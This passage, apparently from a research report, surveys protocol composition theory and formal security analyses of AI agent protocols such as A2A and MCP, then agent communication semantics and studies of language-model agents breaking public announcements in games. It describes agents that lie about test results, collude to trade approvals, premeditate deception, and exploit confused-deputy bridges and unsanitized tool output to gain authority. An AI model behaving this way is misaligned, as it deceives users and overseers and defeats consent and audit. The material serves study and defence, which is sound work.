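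Earlier proofs had mostly treated the full handshake alone. They were meant to show that when two honest parties complete a handshake with each other, no attacker knows their secret. The triple handshake does not contradict that, because in its first step each honest party completes a handshake with Charlie, who knows both secrets as a legitimate party to both sessions. An analysis of renegotiation that left out resumption would also have missed the attack, because after the first step the two message records still contain different certificates. The attack appears only in a model that includes the full handshake, resumption, renegotiation and a dishonest server.

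### Keeping encrypted messages apart

Combining protocols can destroy their guarantees, and nobody can check every combination, so analysts need a condition under which combining them is safe. *Protocol Independence through Disjoint Encryption* (Guttman and Thayer Fábrega, 2000) starts from the rule of thumb that if one protocol treats a certain form of encrypted message as evidence of who is speaking, no other protocol should produce messages of that form.

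They call the protocol under study primary and everything else that runs beside it secondary. The simplest condition would be that no encrypted text ever occurs in both. That is stricter than necessary, since it would forbid the secondary protocol to accept a public-key certificate, whose contents are public anyway, or a ticket, which is an encrypted pass that a server issues and a client shows to other services. Their actual condition, disjoint encryption, has two parts:

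- **Inbound.** If an encrypted text occurs both in a message that the secondary protocol sends and in one that the primary protocol accepts, the secondary participant must not have newly produced it. It may only pass on, in the same form, something it received earlier.
- **Outbound.** If a secondary participant receives an encrypted text that the primary protocol sent, it must not afterwards send a private value from inside that text in any new form.

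A value is private if neither the attacker nor the secondary protocol is a source of it. Guttman and Thayer Fábrega prove that, under these conditions, the primary protocol is independent of the secondary one, which means that any secrecy or authentication goal it achieves alone still holds when the two are combined.

The proof shows that an attacker never needs the secondary protocol. Suppose an attack on the primary protocol uses the secondary one. Then some chain of the attacker's actions leads from a message an honest participant sent in the secondary protocol to a message an honest participant accepted in the primary one. The attack still works if he does all his decrypting and separating first and all his encrypting and joining afterwards. Between the two stages he holds a single item, either an encrypted text or a basic value such as a nonce or a key.

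Consider a value that the attacker takes from a secondary message and uses in a primary one. If it is an encrypted text, the inbound condition means the secondary participant did not create it, so the attacker could have used the earlier copy. If it is a basic value and not private, he could have supplied it himself. If it is private, it must have come from the primary protocol and leaked out through the secondary one, which the outbound condition forbids. Every such chain can therefore be removed, leaving an attack on the primary protocol alone. That attack cannot exist if the primary protocol is secure on its own.

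One consequence of the theorem is that two protocols with no keys in common are always independent. The theorem shows only that the secondary protocol does not undermine the primary one, so an analyst who wants the reverse guarantee has to check the conditions again with the roles exchanged.

Guttman and Thayer Fábrega apply it to the Neuman–Stubblebine protocol, which has two parts. In the first, a server gives Alice and Bob a session key, and Alice shows that she has it by encrypting Bob's nonce. In the second, she reconnects later with a reusable ticket and a new nonce, and Bob encrypts that nonce with the session key. The second part therefore produces a single nonce encrypted with the session key, which the first part accepts as proof. An attacker can use a reconnection to make Bob answer his own challenge, much as Alice did with APG.2 and APG.3, and Bob then completes the first part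 without Alice's involvement.

In the amended version, every encrypted message in the second part contains two items, such as both nonces or Alice's name and a nonce, so none can be mistaken for a single encrypted nonce. The tickets are the only encrypted texts the two parts still share. Disjoint encryption holds, so the second part is not responsible for any flaw that may remain in the first.

### Tagging messages

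A designer can get the same separation by putting the protocol's name or number inside every encrypted message. Guttman and Thayer Fábrega suggested this, and Cremers also sketched a tagging scheme. Cortier and Delaune proved that this is enough under a condition that is easier to check.

Their condition applies to the written descriptions of the protocols, which contain encrypted messages with some parts fixed and others open, such as a nonce the receiver has never seen. Two messages are unifiable if some choice of values for the open parts makes them identical. If no encrypted message in one protocol is unifiable with an encrypted message in the other, the two protocols can share keys safely. In the earlier example, { s } and { Na } are unifiable because Bob will accept anything as Na, including s. With tags, they become { 1, s } and { 2, Na }. No value of Na can make these identical because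 their tags differ, so Bob won't accept the secret as a nonce.

Disjoint encryption, by contrast, has to hold in every possible execution, which is harder to ensure. Cortier and Delaune give an example in which Bob receives a message with the correct tag, 2, whose contents include another encrypted message tagged 1. If he has no key for the inner message, he cannot see the wrong tag, so he cannot reject the message. This violates Guttman and Thayer Fábrega's condition but not the newer one. A designer can confirm that the newer condition holds by reading the two specifications. The newer theorem also requires participants to use their shared long-term keys only as keys, never as message contents.

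Both theorems assume idealized encryption. Guttman and Thayer Fábrega call one assumption crucial to their result: two messages are equal only if they were built in the same way from the same parts. Exclusive-or, the operation that misled Paulson, violates this assumption, because combining a value with the same key twice gives back the original value. *Protocol indepedence through disjoint encryption under Exclusive-OR* (Malladi, 2010) proves a similar theorem that allows for exclusive-or. Every protocol that shares the keys must also follow the discipline, so tagging prevents a chosen protocol attack only among people who refuse to use their keys in untagged protocols. If Bob uses tags in protocol 1 but someone persuades him to install the original protocol 2, with the same key and no tags, he will decrypt { 1, s } and return all of it.

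Tags naming each part of TLS would not have stopped the triple handshake either. Charlie forwarded resumption messages as resumption messages and renegotiation messages as renegotiation messages, so every tag would have been correct. The parts of TLS share long-term keys, but one part also produces a secret that the next relies on, and this requires a guarantee about what the secret is tied to. Ciobâcă and Cortier's *Protocol composition for arbitrary primitives* covers some cases of this kind. It shows that a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a common way for two parties to agree on a key, composes safely with any protocol that then uses the key but does not itself use the Diffie–Hellman operations.

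### What the theorems preserve

A composition theorem can carry over only properties already proved for the parts. Guttman and Thayer Fábrega define a security goal as a claim that if certain events have happened in the primary protocol, then certain other events must also have happened (authentication) or cannot have happened (secrecy). Cortier and Delaune's theorem covers secrecy and several forms of authentication. *Composing security protocols* (Arapinis, Cheval and Delaune, 2014) extends the approach to privacy. All these properties concern who sent a message, who received it and what an attacker can learn.

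In the payment protocol, tags would prevent an attacker from passing off a message copied from another protocol as the reviewer's "accept". Agents that use both A2A and MCP with the same credentials need the same separation. But the worker and the reviewer can still trade approvals across two runs, because they remember their pact and tags separate only messages. Tags also wouldn't expose a false test report, because it would have the right tag, come from the right agent and reach the reviewer unaltered.

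## What formal checks of AI agent protocols have found

The composition theorems apply to exactly specified protocols. A2A and MCP, however, are defined in prose documents with schemas and example code, and both have changed substantially since their release. Before anyone could check them formally, someone had to decide what their rules were and which properties mattered.

### Thirty properties of a host agent

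Allegrini and colleagues, whose financial planner example appeared earlier, built two models that cover A2A and MCP together. The host agent model describes the program that receives and interprets a user's request. This program finds suitable agents and tools in a registry, splits the request into sub-tasks, sends them out in the right order and combines the results. The task lifecycle model follows one sub-task through eleven states, such as "ready", "in progress" and "completed", with branches for retries and fallbacks.

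They state 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the task lifecycle, of six types. An example of each, in simplified notation:

```
liveness       AG( created → AF( completed or error or canceled ) )
safety         AG( completed → previous state was "in progress" )
completeness   AG( request → AF( plan or clarification ) )
fairness       AG( A2A call → AF A2A response )
reachability   EF response
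transition     AG( failed and no fallback → AX( retry or error or canceled ) )
```

As before, AG means "at every point on every path" and AF means "eventually". EF means that at least one path leads to the state, and AX refers to the next state.

The formulas for all thirty properties concern order, progress or structure. The descriptions of a few properties suggest more than their formulas require. One requires the host agent to clarify what the user wants, but even a wrong interpretation satisfies its formula. Allegrini and colleagues describe a fairness property as requiring that calls to MCP servers "eventually succeed", but its formula requires only a response, which could be an error message. No property refers to two agents acting together.

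The closest thing to a check on honesty is a safety property that lets the host agent call an outside agent or tool only if a "validation module" has approved it. The module's job includes assessing behavior, so it might catch a dishonest agent. But Allegrini and colleagues treat it as a trusted component, meaning that they assume it exists and works correctly. It also would not stop one of the dangers they describe, in which an agent without access to a sensitive tool gives an innocent-sounding task to an agent that has access, because both agents may have passed validation.

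These thirty formulas are requirements for a system to meet. Allegrini and colleagues leave deriving models from real code and searching them for violations to future work. A review of MCP security, *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), likewise describes formal verification in this area as "largely open".

### From the text of a standard to a model

*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, March 2026) checked the standards themselves. It covered MCP, A2A, the Agent Communication Protocol, the Agent Client Protocol (which connects code editors to coding agents) and ANP.

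The researchers first collected the official documents for each protocol and ranked them, so that normative text outweighs schemas and example code where these conflict. They then extracted every clause that affects behavior and noted whom it binds and how strongly. Internet standards indicate this strength with fixed words, using MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation and MAY for an option. For MCP, they extracted 37 clauses from eight documents.

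Each clause then becomes a structured record of who may act, under what conditions, and what changes as a result. The records distinguish steps the protocol allows, events in the environment such as an expiring credential, and moves by an attacker. A compiler turns the records into TLA+, a language for describing a system as states and steps. The model checker TLC then searches for a state that violates a given property. Zheng and Zhang check each property separately because TLC stops at the first violation it finds. Finally, they replay the resulting traces against real software to see whether it allows the same behavior as the model.

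The properties come from eleven principles that Zheng and Zhang think any agent protocol should satisfy:

| Principle | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Identity verifiability | No action succeeds for an agent without a verified identity |
| Capability attestation | Cryptography ties each list of tools or skills to the agent that declares it |
| Delegation monotonicity | An agent delegates only capabilities it has itself |
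| Prompt integrity | Outside text, such as a tool's output, cannot change an agent's instructions |
| Consent explicitness | The user approves each sensitive operation before it happens |
| Audit completeness | Every operation leaves a record |
| Fail-secure defaults | After an error, the most restrictive behavior applies |
| Credential and registry integrity | Closing a session revokes its credentials |
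| Wire format integrity | Every message has a defined structure and a valid type |
| Session lifecycle | The rules cover every state a session can reach |
| Composition safety | Security properties survive when protocols run together |

Only wire format and session lifecycle correspond roughly to what this report calls well-formed. The other principles ask for more, but some of them shrink when they become formulas. Audit completeness turns into the condition that there are at least as many audit records as messages, which a log full of false entries would meet. Delegation monotonicity becomes:

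```
for all agents A and B, A ≠ B :   delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_capabilities[A]
```

This limits what B can receive from A, but not what B does with it.

TLC found 33 violations among the 55 combinations of protocol and principle. Zheng and Zhang sort properties by the source of the requirement to avoid reporting every failure as a bug. Failing a requirement marked MUST in the standard is non-conformance, and failing one marked SHOULD is a missed recommendation. Another class contains requirements that the researchers added where the standard had none. The last class covers whole areas that a standard leaves undefined.

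According to Zheng and Zhang, the official MCP library did not conform to the MCP specification. The specification requires servers to sanitize tool outputs, meaning to remove text that a language model might mistake for an instruction, but the library did no sanitizing. A2A has a different problem with delegation. Its standard sets no limit on what an agent may pass on, so an agent can delegate more authority than it received without breaking any A2A rule.

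### Consent that gets lost between protocols

Zheng and Zhang also built five combined models, each joining two protocols, or two copies of one, through a bridge, which is a program that takes what arrives under one set of rules and passes it on under another. Of the models' 21 composition properties, 20 failed, and the other held by construction. They report that none of these failures would show up in an analysis of one protocol alone.

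One of the patterns concerns consent. One protocol may require an agent to ask the user before it carries out a sensitive operation, while a second protocol can trigger the same operation but has no message for asking. If the bridge routes a request through the second protocol, the operation goes ahead without the user being asked. This breaks neither protocol's rules, because the second has no consent rule and the first never handled the operation. Computer scientists call the bridge a confused deputy, because it uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who should not have that authority.

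Tags, which prevent many classical composition failures, would not help here because nobody mistakes one protocol's messages for the other's. The bridge would have to refuse the operation without consent, however the request arrives, but neither standard specifies this check.

Delegation can also fail at a bridge between protocols. In the combined model of MCP and A2A, misleading text from an MCP tool reaches the bridge, and an A2A agent ends up with more authority than anyone granted it. Neither protocol's audit records show the bridge's part in this.

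The claim that no single-protocol analysis could find these failures is true, but partly by definition, because several composition properties refer to the state of the bridge between protocols, which a model of one protocol doesn't include. The weaknesses that combine at the bridge, unsanitized text in MCP and unlimited delegation in A2A, can each be found by examining one protocol alone.

### How much the failures prove

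The March models are small, with two or three agents and two capabilities. A violation in a small system is still a violation, so the size matters mainly for the checks that passed. Zheng and Zhang, unlike Lowe, have no proof that extends their results to larger systems, and they say that a pass guarantees nothing about those systems.

A failed check is also only as reliable as the model's match with the standard, as two studies of ANP show. In March, Zheng and Zhang called it the Agent Negotiation Protocol, worked from a white paper, and judged it the least mature of the five protocols, with gaps in its message format and session rules. In June, a follow-up, *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), called it the Agent Network Protocol and used its public repository as the source. There, ANP had the strongest built-in mechanisms in the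 study and passed on message format, session lifecycle and identity. The verdict probably changed more because the source documents were different than because ANP improved in three months.

Zheng and Zhang had withheld the combined models' full traces and the tests on real software until the maintainers had time to respond. The June study provides much of this material. It reports 35 findings in another grid of 55 cells, 12 of them confirmed in real software. Ten other cells passed, and the remaining ten did not apply or were not checked. All ten passes are for message format, session lifecycle, identity or capability attestation. Explicit consent failed in all five protocols.

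The June study has eight models of combined protocols with 43 security requirements, 30 of which failed. This failure rate is not comparable with the figure of 20 out of 21, though it is lower. Twelve of the 43 are requirements that the bridge itself should preserve, such as not inventing a login or hiding a record of delegation.

Many of the failures are still judged against the researchers' own principles. Zheng and colleagues count only breaches of a MUST as protocol violations, which excludes A2A's failures on delegation, consent, audit and credentials. In such cases the model checker adds less than the number of failures suggests. If a standard sets no limit on delegation and the model includes an attacker who exceeds limits, the search will find excessive delegation. A careful reader of the standard could have predicted this, although the trace shows that the bad state is reachable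 and gives testers a sequence of steps to replay.

A2A leaves authorization to existing identity systems, which is arguably reasonable for a communication standard. A company can still require consent for its own agents. But A2A is meant to let agents from different organizations work together, and one organization cannot rely on a consent rule that only the other has adopted.

In their June study, Zheng and colleagues therefore examined who is responsible for each control. They found 32 gaps in responsibility or enforcement. In 18 of them, the specification makes someone responsible, but the official software has no mechanism to enforce the control. They found no standard that makes anyone responsible for the bridges between protocols. Beyond message format and session handling, ANP's identity check was the only security control with both someone responsible for it and working enforcement.

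### Analyses that assume obedient agents

*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) counts something as a vulnerability only if it defeats a security goal stated in the A2A specification. This partly avoids the objection that researchers test protocols against principles they wrote themselves. The paper's adversary also obeys every MUST and SHOULD and switches on every optional safeguard, so no finding depends on a skipped precaution.

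A language model helped turn version 1.0.0 of the specification into 929 formal statements, which were then combined into one model with 37 states and 76 transitions. The analysis found eleven vulnerabilities. Experts rejected about a quarter of the tool's reported findings. A language model that worked from the specification without the formal model did much worse, as all nine attacks it proposed broke some rule of the protocol.

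One of the eleven involves delegation. A2A authenticates each hop separately. If Alice's agent passes a task to a second agent, which passes it to a third, the third can confirm that it is talking to the second but cannot verify that the task began with Alice. An agent in the middle can misuse the credentials it forwards without breaking the protocol's rules. As in the Needham–Schroeder protocol, the message lacks a name that its receiver needs.

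Lotfi and colleagues reported this and one other finding to A2A's maintainers, who responded and are working with them on changes. The researchers also found that an agent can follow the protocol and still advertise skills it does not have. This seems to contradict the June study, in which A2A passed the check on capability attestation, but the two studies may have tested different properties. A signature can tie a list of skills to the agent that published it without showing that the agent has those skills.

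The standards have also changed. The June tests used a pre-1.0 version of the A2A library, but *A2ABreak* shows that version 1.0.0 still has gaps in delegation. MCP's July release made every request self-contained, so any check of whether closing a session revokes its credentials would need rewriting.

Agent payment protocols have received the most thorough formal checks so far. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined four of them with Tamarin, which can handle an unlimited number of simultaneous protocol runs. They did not assume that the agent would keep to what the user wanted. Most of their properties require every effect, such as a delivery, to have a matching earlier condition, such as a payment for the same item.

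Of 86 cases, 46 reproduced known problems or calibrated the method, and 40 were new. Many arise because a user may authorize a purchase before the seller or the terms are final. Each later step can then be valid even though the transaction as a whole no longer matches what the user approved, and this can happen within a single protocol. For each violation, Jiang and colleagues identified the missing rule, added the smallest repair that would supply it and checked the property again, so maintainers have proposed repairs as well as a list of failures. Some details remain unpublished while developers work on fixes.

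### Two other ways of counting

Mahipal (2026), in *Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems*, studied translation between MCP, A2A and FIPA-ACL, an older language for agents. Of 87 formal verdicts, 77 confirmed a property and ten found a violation, totals that look like the reverse of Zheng and Zhang's. The results probably differ because the studies checked different properties. Mahipal obtained 80 of the verdicts with Tamarin and ProVerif, tools that specialize in secrecy and authentication, while Zheng and Zhang examined consent, delegation and audit. Neither study's totals measure how secure agent protocols are.

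Mahipal's main result is that a message translated from MCP into FIPA-ACL and back loses its login credentials, because FIPA-ACL, designed in 2002, has no place for them. Mahipal argues that no gateway can restore them, which is true if the gateway sees only the translated message. A gateway that kept its own copy could in principle reattach them, but everyone would then have to trust it.

In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) rated twelve weaknesses in MCP, A2A, ANP and Agora (which lets agents negotiate their own rules) by multiplying a likelihood score by an impact score. They did not try to prove anything about most of these risks. The scores come from design documents and expert judgment, because there were too few public deployments to provide incident data. No protocol was rated low on every risk. ANP did best on identity,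 which agrees with the June verdict but not the March one.

Anbiaee and colleagues tested one risk directly. MCP does not tie a tool's name to its provider, so two servers can offer tools with the same name. In a simulated payment task, the wrong provider received none, all or about half of the requests, depending on how the client chose between the two. It received about half when the client chose at random between identical descriptions. Because the results depend on how the client chooses, they are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, but they show that a client can follow MCP and still send a payment request to the wrong party. Anbiaee and colleagues propose tying each tool's identity to its provider with a signature.

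### If every gap were closed

If the maintainers fixed everything on these lists, every agent would have a verified identity and could delegate no more authority than it had. Users would approve sensitive operations, their approval would carry over from one protocol to the next, and every bridge would keep a full log. These fixes would be very useful because a dishonest agent would have access to less, and an investigator could tell afterwards who had asked whom for what.

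In the payment example, the worker could still lie and collude with the reviewer. Both agents have genuine identities and act within their authority, and the log accurately records the false report. If the user has to approve the payment, they will base their decision on that report. Signatures do not prevent this. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) notes that signatures on A2A's Agent Cards show where a card came from and that nobody has altered it, but not that its claims are true.

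Allegrini and colleagues assume a validation module, which comes closer than the other safeguards in these studies to addressing the lie itself. But the module approves agents before the host calls them, so an agent that behaved well during the assessment could still lie later.

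## Correct messages with false content

One remedy for a lying worker is a standard that forbids lying, and designers of agent software tried this in the 1990s. They built agent communication languages, which define a small set of message types, such as "inform", "request" and "agree", with meanings that programs from different companies can share. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) standardized one of them, FIPA-ACL, the older language in Mahipal's translation study. An agent that uses "inform" to report something it does not believe violates the FIPA-ACL standard.

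### What "inform" required

FIPA (2002) defines each message type by two conditions. The feasibility precondition has to hold before an agent may send the message, and the rational effect is what the sender hopes to achieve. When agent i informs agent j of a statement φ, the conditions are:

```
feasibility precondition :   B_i φ  ∧  ¬B_i ( Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ )
rational effect          :   B_j φ
```

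B_i φ means that i believes φ. Bif_j φ means that j believes either φ or its negation, and Uif_j φ means that j is unsure but thinks one of the two more likely. So i must believe φ and must not think that j already has a view on it. The aim is for j to believe φ too, but whether it does depends on how far j trusts i's sincerity and reliability.

FIPA builds several other message types from "inform". An agent that sends "agree" informs the other that it intends to do a job, and one that sends "failure" reports that an attempt failed. The rule that an agent must believe what it says therefore covers promises and progress reports as well as statements of fact.

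In the payment protocol, the worker's report would be an "inform" whose content is that the code passes its tests. A worker that tested yesterday's version by mistake meets the precondition because it believes this, while a worker that saw the failures doesn't meet it. FIPA's standard therefore distinguishes a lie from a mistake, which the recorded messages could not show. But a footnote excludes agents that have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, from the specification's scope. The definition therefore describes how honest agents communicate, as does BAN logic, which assumed that every sender believed what it sent.

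### The verification problem

A rule of this kind is useful against dishonest agents only if someone can tell when an agent breaks it. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Wooldridge (1998) asked for definitions that would let an independent observer determine whether an agent conforms. In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, Wooldridge (1999) restated the problem as deciding whether a given program respects the meaning of a communication language whenever it uses that language. He called it trivial to check the program's syntax, which covers only the form of messages.

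An observer who sees only messages cannot solve this problem for FIPA's "inform", because the honest worker and the liar send the same ones. The precondition is a requirement on the sender, so someone with access to the sender's program could try to verify that it sends "inform φ" only when it believes φ. But as Wooldridge pointed out, nobody knew how to attribute beliefs of FIPA's kind to programs. Suppose the worker's program has a variable called "failures", which is currently zero. That might amount to a belief that the tests passed, or the variable might be left over from an earlier job, and the FIPA definition gives no way to decide. *Speech-Act Based Communication in Agent Programming* concludes more generally that definitions based on mental states make it impossible to determine whether an arbitrary program implements them.

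One solution is to restrict how agents are programmed. Moreira, Wooldridge and Bordini (2011) define the meaning of messages in terms of a programming language that represents an agent's beliefs explicitly, so an inspector with access to the agent can look up whether it believes φ. But the method works only for agents written in that kind of language, and a dishonest programmer could still store one thing as a belief and have the agent act on another.

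Wooldridge took a different route and replaced belief with knowledge, which he defined for any program. A program's local state is its current position in the code together with the contents of its memory. The program knows φ if φ is true in every possible state of the whole system in which its own local state would be the same:

```
K_i φ  holds in state g   if   φ holds in every state g′ where  local_i(g′) = local_i(g)
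```

Suppose the worker can send its report only after the test software has written "0 failures" to the worker's memory, and nobody can change the code after that. The code then passes in every state that fits the worker's memory, so the worker knows that it passes. If somebody can change the code after the tests, the worker's memory is the same whether or not the current version passes, so the worker doesn't know. Its report then breaks the rule even if it was made in good faith.

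This requirement is stricter than sincerity, and an analyst can check it by proof. The proof requires the worker's program and a model of everything else that could change the code. Wooldridge presented his language as a proof of concept and demonstrated it on a simple example system.

The definition applies in principle to an agent built on a language model, whose local state would include the text it has read so far. But a proof would have to show that the model never writes "tests passed" after reading a log full of failures. Bollig and colleagues avoid such a proof by treating each call to a model as an opaque function. A language model also doesn't come with a list of beliefs that an inspector can read. An inspector can ask the model what it believes, but the answer is also a message that may be false.

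### Public commitments

Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, gave up on private beliefs as the test of compliance. Communication is public, he argued, so its meaning should be public too. Someone who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whatever they had in mind. In the same way, an agent that sends a message takes on commitments to the receiver. C(x, y, p) means that agent x is committed to agent y that p holds:

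```
inform(x, y, p)      C( x, y, p )                      p is true
                     C( x, y, x believes p )           x is sincere

promise(x, y, p)     C( x, y, p will happen )          x will bring p about
                     C( x, y, x intends p )            x is sincere
```

The sender also commits to the wider group that it has good grounds for the message. For "inform", this means that it has reason to know the content, and for "promise", that it can do what it promises.

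An observer can record these commitments and check them against what happens. If the worker promises to deliver by noon on Friday and has delivered nothing by then, the observer can tell that it broke its promise without knowing what it was thinking. Singh's basic formula for a promise has no deadline. It requires only that p happen eventually, which is a liveness property, so an observer could never point to a moment when the promise was definitely broken. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, so a finite record can show a violation.

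Singh's *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (2008) later distinguished an agent's obligation to bring something about from its position on a claimed fact. An observer needs different evidence to check each. A record of later actions may be enough to show whether an agent kept a promise to deliver, but to check the report "the code passes its tests", the payer must run the tests or trust someone who has.

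Even then, the payer learns only whether the report is true. The commitment to sincerity remains, and Singh conceded that in open systems "agents cannot safely determine whether or not another agent is sincere". An agent sometimes gives itself away by making contradictory statements, but an observer can't count on that. The following table compares the three definitions for a worker that reports that its code passes:

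| What happened | FIPA: sender believes it | Wooldridge: sender knows it | Singh: sender is committed to its truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker tested the final code, which passes | Met | Met | Kept |
| Worker tested the wrong version, and the final code fails | Met | Broken | Broken |
| Worker saw the final code fail | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Worker ran no tests and expected failure, but the code passes | Broken | Broken | Kept |
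| Who can check | Someone who can read the worker's beliefs | Someone with the program and a model of its surroundings | Anyone who can run the tests |

The last column may be enough for the payer, which wants working code and can demand its money back whether the worker lied or made a mistake. The difference between a lie and a mistake matters more when the payer decides whether to rehire the worker or how many of its earlier reports to recheck. Commitments also help less when the claim leaves nothing to test. For example, a reviewer's "accept" may imply "I read this code carefully", but without some record of the review, the payer cannot find out whether that is true.

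In lecture slides for a course on service-oriented computing, Singh (2018) still described compliance as impossible under the older definitions based on mental states. That claim is too strong for agents whose beliefs an inspector can read, but it is fair for agents that belong to different companies and run on private servers.

### When a message can carry information

Economists study the same problem by asking when a selfish sender would tell the truth. They call a message cheap talk if sending it is free and binds nobody. *Strategic Information Transmission*, by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), gives the standard analysis. In its model, an informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both.

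Suppose that in the payment protocol, the payer pays 100 for accepted work, and the worker faces no consequences if the code later fails. The worker then prefers acceptance whether or not the tests passed, so it always reports success, and a payer who understands this learns nothing from the report. Now suppose the worker must repair any accepted code that fails, at a cost of 150. Passing off bad code would leave it 50 worse off than rejection, so it does best to report honestly, and the payer can believe it. Sending the report is free in both cases, but the repair cost makes the worker and the payer want the same work accepted.

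Agents' interests usually agree only in part. Suppose a worker knows how many hours of computing time a job needs, and an allocator knows only that any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The allocator wants to grant exactly what the job needs, but the worker wants 10 hours more as a safety margin. Each agent's loss is the square of the difference between the hours granted and the hours it wants.

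Exact reports don't work here. If the allocator believed them, a worker that needed 50 hours would ask for 60. But a cruder exchange does work, in which the worker says only "small" or "large":

```
"small"  means a need of 0 to 30      →   allocator grants 15
"large"  means a need of 30 to 100    →   allocator grants 65
```

A worker that needs exactly 30 hours wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. One that needs less does better with 15, and one that needs more does better with 65, so no worker gains by using the wrong word. The allocator can therefore trust the words, although they reveal much less than the worker knows. As the worker's interests move away from the allocator's, fewer distinct messages can carry information:

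| Extra hours the worker wants | Most distinct messages that can be credible |
|---|---|
| 0 | No limit, so the worker can report its exact need |
| 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing |

These are upper limits. If the allocator ignores every message, the worker has no reason to choose its words carefully, and the allocator is then right to ignore them, even when their interests agree completely. The analysis also assumes that both sides know how far their interests differ and reason correctly from that. A receiver that reasons this way discounts every claim by the right amount, which makes it hard to fool. Agents built on language models may not reason this way, so researchers have to observe how they treat one another's messages.

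### Promises that the researchers assigned

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six well-known games. One of them is the Diner's Dilemma, in which a group agrees to split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish costs 2 and gives 5 units of enjoyment, while an expensive one costs 8 and gives 10. With five diners, the payoffs are:

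```
all order cheap             5 − 10/5  =  3.0  each
one orders expensive       10 − 16/5  =  6.8  for that diner,  5 − 16/5 = 1.8 for the others
all order expensive        10 − 40/5  =  2.0  each
```

Switching to the expensive dish adds 5 units of enjoyment but only 1.2 to the diner's own share of the bill, so the diner is better off switching whatever the others order. Every diner also wants the others to order the cheap dish. If all the diners are selfish, the announcement "I'll order the cheap dish" is therefore uninformative cheap talk.

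The researchers assigned the announcements instead of having the models write them. In each scenario, they gave one model the rules and told it what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced. The prompt told the model to maximize its payout and asked for its actual choice and a brief reason. The researchers tested every distinct combination of announcements for groups of three, four and five, asked each question five times and took the most common answer.

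On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and hardly changed with group size.

These rates depend heavily on which promises the researchers assigned. In the Public Goods game, players put 0 to 5 tokens into a shared pool, and a selfish player does best by contributing nothing. A player that always contributed nothing would break five promises in six, or 83%. In the Diner's Dilemma, a player that always ordered the expensive dish would break half. GPT-5's rates were 83% and 50% at every group size, so in these two games it behaved as though the announcement did not exist. But the percentages also reflect how many of the assigned promises were against the player's interest.

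Breaking a promise does not always hurt anyone. Shi and colleagues sorted broken promises by their effect on the player and the group, assuming that the other players kept their word. When a model could gain by breaking its promise without harming the group, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% when it could gain only at the group's expense. Some broken promises were generous, such as catching fewer fish than announced so that a shared lake would not collapse.

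Shi and colleagues call every departure a lie, which is a looser use of the word than FIPA's because the model had no chance to be sincere or insincere about the announcement. They also had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 departures for awareness of breaking a promise. For most models, the majority of departures scored low, often because the reasoning did not mention the announcement. They take this as a sign that the models were maximizing payoffs without reflection. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and a model may leave out something it considered.

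### Separating the plan from the promise

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models make their own announcements. Five agents played one of the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, then announced an action to the group in turn, and finally chose its real action after seeing all the announcements. Afterward the agents saw what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness, and these ratings went into the next round's planning prompt. The study used GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 and recorded about 126,000 decisions.

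With three steps to compare, the researchers could separate cases that look the same to the other players:

| Private plan | Announcement | Action | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | Honest |
| Cheap | Cheap | Expensive | Impulsive departure |
| Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | Premeditated deception |
| Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | Planned lie, but the agent kept its word |

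An observer who applies Singh's test to the announcement and the action can detect both the impulsive and the premeditated departure but can't tell them apart. FIPA's condition does distinguish them, because only the premeditated announcement was insincere when the agent made it. Here, a private plan rather than a hidden belief makes the announcement insincere.

In groups that used a single model, the rate of broken announcements depended on the game at least as much as on the model:

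| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

Claude kept its word in all 1,000 of its decisions in Weakest Link, in which the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward, but a perfect record in one game is poor evidence about behavior in another. Where models broke their announcements most often, their private plans had already described the departure in more than 90% of cases. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which one player must accept a smaller loss to spare the group a larger one. Only 4.5% of its broken announcements in that game were premeditated.

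Agents could break their announcements at similar rates but behave in opposite ways. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap dishes, ordered expensive ones and earned 2.00 each. Llama agents broke their announcements slightly more often, in 98.4% of cases, but they announced expensive dishes and ordered cheap ones. They earned 2.99 each, close to the best possible result for the whole group.

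The announcements sometimes became more honest with experience. When Claude and GPT-5.2 shared a table, both at first announced cheap and ordered expensive about nine times out of ten. By the fourth round they were announcing expensive and ordering it. Their average trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, but they still earned 2.00 because they kept ordering expensive instead of cooperating.

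Mixed groups that included Llama had a different problem. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02, while they earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated announcements as commitments, while the other models treated them as nonbinding. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

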